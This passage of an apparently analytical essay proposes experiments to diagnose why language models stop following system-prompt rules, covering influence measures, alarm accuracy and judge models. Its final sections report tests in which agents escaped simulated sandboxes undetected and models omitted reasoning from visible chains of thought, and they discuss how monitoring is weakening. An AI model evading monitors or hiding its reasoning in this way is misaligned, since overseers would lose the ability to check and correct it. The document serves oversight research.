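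If models often stop following instructions because they no longer represent them, coverage should fall as compliance falls. Gressel and colleagues did not measure compliance in each window, so their results don't show whether this happens. A direct test would use responses that follow a rule at first and break it later, with a label for whether the model complied each time the rule applied. The signal would have to change before the first violation, because a probe that reacts only after a forbidden bullet point appears does no better than a program that searches the text for bullet points.

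Long conversations pose a further problem because the directions themselves can change. Yang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues in which a model first represented statements as false and later in the conversation represented them as true. If the direction for a formatting rule changes in the same way, a probe trained on the first turn could wrongly indicate at turn 50 that the model had stopped following the rule.

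## A test that tells lost, neglected and overridden instructions apart

No single measurement can identify why a model broke a rule. Even if the model restates the rule correctly, or a probe finds the rule in its hidden states, the rule may not have affected the reply. An experiment could separate the causes by taking several measurements at the same point in the same conversation. None of the studies discussed so far does this, so this design is a proposal and its predictions are untested. It takes its checks from the human experiments on goal neglect and its measures from research on models.

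### The procedure

Suppose an agent spends 40 steps investigating a server failure, and its system prompt bans bullet points. The experimenter first runs some short conversations with the rule and some without it. If the model breaks the rule even in a short conversation, its later violations are not drift. If it rarely uses bullet points without the rule, later compliance is weak evidence that the rule has an effect.

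In the full task, the user asks for a written summary at every fourth step, ten in all, and a program scores every rule separately in each summary. The user asks for summaries of similar length, whereas Gamage did not control the length of the replies and acknowledges that the number of opportunities to use a bullet point therefore varied. Scoring all ten summaries in each conversation would also show whether a model that breaks a rule goes back to following it.

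Just before each summary, the software saves the conversation and runs several copies from that point. An experimenter can return a model to the moment before a mistake as often as necessary, which is impossible with a person.

| Change to the copy | What it measures |
|---|---|
| None | How often another attempt complies by chance |
| A question asking for the rules | Whether the model can restate the rule |
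| Neutral text in place of the rule | The rule's influence on the next tokens |
| A content-free alert | Whether an interruption is enough to restore compliance |
| The rule again, word for word | Whether a full reminder restores compliance |

The alert might be "Please pause before you write the next part." It should not mention rules or formatting, because a message like "check your instructions" would direct the model to the system prompt. Any added message could change the reply, so another copy should receive an unrelated sentence of the same length.

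The experimenter should run the copies on every occasion, including when the model complies, to see whether the measurements differ between successes and failures. If an alert raised the recovery rate from 20% to 50%, the experiment would need about 40 failures per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Counterfactual influence

Counterfactual influence is how much the next-token probabilities change when the software removes the instruction and keeps the rest of the text. One way to measure it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

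influence = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x)), added up over every possible next token x

Here p(x) is the probability of token x with the instruction and q(x) is its probability without it. Suppose that only two tokens can start the next line: a hyphen, which begins a bullet point, and an ordinary word. The hyphen has a probability of 70% without the rule and 20% with it. The influence is then

0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.7) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.3) = −0.25 + 0.78 = 0.53

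| Situation | Hyphen without the rule | Hyphen with the rule | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule works | 70% | 20% | 0.53 |
| The rule has almost no effect | 70% | 66% | 0.004 |
| The rule has an effect, but a habit is stronger | 98% | 90% | 0.08 |

In the last row, the rule makes an ordinary word five times as likely, but the model still starts a bullet point nine times out of ten.

The divergence is positive whether the rule makes the hyphen more or less likely. Rana found that a ban sometimes raised the probability of the banned word, so the experimenter should also record the direction of the change. The calculation should cover only the tokens where the rule matters. If a 200-token summary has four line starts with an influence of 0.53 each and the rule affects nothing else, the average over all tokens is only 0.01.

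Even a harmless change to the prompt shifts the probabilities slightly, so the measurement needs a baseline. Marklová and colleagues show how to get one. They had Llama-3.1-8B write 100 tokens of poetry about each of 1,089 animals or groups of animals. They then gave the model the same poems after a reworded request for a poem, and again after a request to rate the poem, and recorded how far each token's probability had moved.

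Rewording the request moved the probabilities by 0.010 on average, and changing the task moved them by 0.034. With more prompts, the averages ranged from 0.010 to 0.024 for rewordings and from 0.028 to 0.040 for changes of task. A rewording that mentioned a child who wanted to hear a poem had about twice the effect of a near copy of the original request. A test of drift would therefore need several paraphrases of the rule to measure how much change comes from wording alone.

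Marklová and colleagues measured only the tokens that appeared in the poems, so they could not detect a shift among the tokens the model could have written instead. Testing a rule against bullet points requires the full set of probabilities, because the experimenter needs to know how likely a hyphen was even when the model wrote a word. Many commercial models do not provide these probabilities, but the experimenter can still compare how often complete replies comply with and without the rule, as Zhu did. With 50 replies per condition and compliance near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points, so this comparison detects only large effects.

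### When French text calls for more French

A model can follow an instruction perfectly even when the instruction has almost no measurable influence. Suppose a model is told to write in French and has already written ten pages of it. The next word might have a 99% chance of being French with the instruction and 97% without it. The influence is only 0.009, because the French text already makes more French likely.

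Xiang's free-writing test suggested that text can continue in a prompt's language after the prompt's own influence has faded, though it doesn't always. In three scenes, a small Qwen model switched languages in 4 to 11 of every 32 texts, mostly to Chinese.

A low influence can therefore mean that the instruction would do little to return the model to French if it slipped into another language. To test this, the experimenter can edit a copy of the conversation so that the last few replies are in English, then measure the influence again. If the next word now has an 80% chance of being French with the instruction and a 10% chance without it, the influence is 1.4, which means the instruction still works and the French text had hidden its effect. If the influence stays near zero, the earlier compliance probably came from copying.

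When a model reasons before answering and its reasoning includes "no bullet points", removing the original rule may hardly change the next token. The experimenter should therefore remove the rule before the reasoning begins and compare complete replies with and without it.

### What each cause predicts

The table shows the results to expect after a violation. An unread rule is in the context but gets little attention. An outcompeted rule influences the model less than a habit or the model's earlier replies do. A rule is overridden when the model follows another instruction instead.

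| State of the rule | Restatement probe | Influence | After an alert | After a full reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Usually wrong | Zero | No recovery | Recovery |
| Unread | Correct | Near zero | Some recovery | Recovery |
| Outcompeted | Correct | Clear but too weak | Little recovery | Partial recovery |
| Deliberately overridden | Correct | Near zero or clear | Little recovery | Little recovery |

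A deleted rule has exactly zero influence, since there is nothing left to remove. The model might still restate the rule correctly, because it can infer it from its own earlier replies if, for example, they all begin with "STATUS:". The saved input shows whether the rule was still there.

A rule the model hasn't read can be hard to distinguish from one it has read but that a very strong habit overrides. If the hyphen has a probability of 99.9% without the rule and 99% with it, the influence is only 0.014, although the rule makes an ordinary word ten times as likely. Comparing each token's odds with and without the rule would reveal this effect. The experimenter could also rewrite the model's earlier bulleted replies as prose. If the model then complies again, the earlier replies were probably overriding the rule.

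Outcompeted and overridden rules can produce the same results in every column. Replacing the competing instruction with neutral text would show whether the conflict mattered, but not whether the model deliberately chose one instruction over the other. Evidence of that choice would have to come from the model's reasoning, such as a statement that the user's latest request takes priority.

The two reminders are also imperfect tests. An alert might help with an overridden rule by interrupting a pattern of bulleted replies. A full reminder adds a second copy of the rule, puts it closer to the reply and makes it seem important, so if the model starts following the rule again, we can't tell which of these helped. The prediction for the alert is the least certain, since the evidence on alerts from people is limited and models may respond differently.

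The cause of failure can also vary between runs. If half of the failures came from deletion and half from habit, the average results would suggest that the rule had a moderate influence, which would be wrong for both groups. The experimenter should classify each failure before averaging.

### Controls

The experiment has to separate the effect of the added text's length from the effect of its content. One set of conversations could contain relevant logs and another unrelated text of the same length. Experimenters should measure that length with the tested model's own tokenizer. Gamage used an OpenAI tokenizer, although the two models in the padding condition came from Google and Meta.

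The test should also vary the number of rules separately from the length of the text. For example, it could give the model two or eight rules in a conversation of 5,000 or 50,000 tokens, in all four combinations. Some of the extra rules should apply only to situations that never arise, to show whether unused rules do harm, as they did in people.

Comparing prohibitions with requirements takes equal care. Gamage's policy file combined the two in one instruction, "Use numbered lists only; never bullet points". A better comparison would give some models "Never use bullet points" and others "Write every summary in full paragraphs", then score both groups for bullet points.

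Scoring errors can look like drift if they become more common in later replies. People should therefore check a random sample of early and late replies, including those that the program or judge model passed.

Some conversations should run without any copies to check that the probes do not act as reminders. Their compliance should match that of the main conversations. Agents that can change files need a separate sandbox for each copy, or an action in one copy could affect the others. The restatement probe should come immediately before the reply it is meant to explain. In Kruthof's experiment, the last probe followed turn 5, but the judges scored the proposal from turn 6.

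### What an alarm must achieve

A measurement that separates failures from successes in an experiment may still make a poor alarm. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of its replies, and an alarm detects 90% of violations but also goes off on 5% of compliant replies. In 1,000 replies there are 20 violations, and the alarm catches 18 of them. It also goes off on 49 of the 980 compliant replies, so only 18 of its 67 alarms are correct.

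| Violations in 1,000 checks | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 20 | 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 20 | 1% | 18 | 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| 2 | 5% | 2 | 50 | 3% |

All five rows assume the alarm catches 90% of violations. An experiment that deliberately produces many failures can therefore make an alarm look much more useful than it would be in ordinary use.

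A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first check's, about 16 of the 18 true alarms and 2 of the 49 false ones remain. Two checks that rely on the same clue would remove fewer false alarms, because they would tend to be wrong on the same cases.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the developer does after an alarm. Repeating a rule that still applies uses few tokens, so a developer might tolerate three false alarms for every true one. Stopping the agent for human review takes much more time. If a task has 100 occasions to follow the rule and the false-alarm rate is 5% per occasion, an agent that never broke the rule would still be stopped about five times.

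### Code checks and judge models

The simplest way to detect a violation of a rule about visible output is to have a program check the output. The program can run on every reply and block a violation before the user sees it, but it detects only the pattern its author specified. Gamage's program counted any line that began with a hyphen or asterisk followed by a space as a bullet point. It would flag a list quoted from a configuration file but miss a bullet point written with "•". Another check accepted any five-digit incident number, even though the policy required a particular one.

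Many rules have no simple pattern that a program can search for. In Kruthof's benchmark, programs could check only 104 of the 234 hard constraints. On those 104, the programs agreed with a judge model in 96.3% of cases, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement. The models satisfied most constraints, so two checks that passed nearly everything would agree most of the time by chance.

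A judge model can assess rules that code cannot, such as whether a study stays within its stated scope, but it can make large errors. Human raters found violations in 30 of Kruthof's proposals, and the judges' scores indicated a clear violation in only 5 of them. The scores also indicated a clear violation in 2 of the 79 proposals where the raters found none. At those rates, if 2% of replies contained a violation, 1,000 checks would produce about 3 true alarms and 25 false ones.

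The scores also depend on the judge's prompt. In a test on five of Kruthof's seven models, a judge with a more sceptical prompt scored 87% of the knows-but-violates cases as clear violations. Under the original prompt, the figure was about 9% across all seven models. A developer would need to compare the judge's scores with human ratings before choosing how strict to make it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested judge models that saw only the actions of agents instructed to escape from a simulated sandbox. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused, and AISI tested a pre-release version without safeguards. The judge caught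 nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions. A model that has lost track of a formatting rule has no reason to hide it, so these tests are harder on a judge than ordinary drift would be.

### How far to trust visible reasoning

A judge model can also read the agent's visible reasoning, which can reveal things the output alone cannot, such as a decision to follow a later request instead of the system prompt. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes between monitoring the steps a model took and monitoring why it gave an answer. Finding the rule in the reasoning shows that it came up in those steps, but not whether it influenced the reply.

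A model may also use the rule without mentioning it in its reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous limit among the tested models was about 6 minutes. Applying a rule about bullet points takes far less work than solving one of these problems, so a model may not need to write anything about it.

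Evidence on whether models can control their visible reasoning has become less reassuring during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that frontier models had little of this control. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase it, and that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down. The study used these two abilities as imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, and concluded that monitoring through visible reasoning will become harder as models improve.

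In AISI's December tests, recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected. The tests don't show how often models omit a rule from their reasoning without being told to, which is the figure that matters most for drift.

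In the proposed experiment, a trace that records a decision to follow a competing request would be good evidence of an override, especially if removing that request restored compliance. A trace with no mention of the rule would be much weaker evidence of neglect, so the experimenter would still have to remove the rule and see whether the replies changed.
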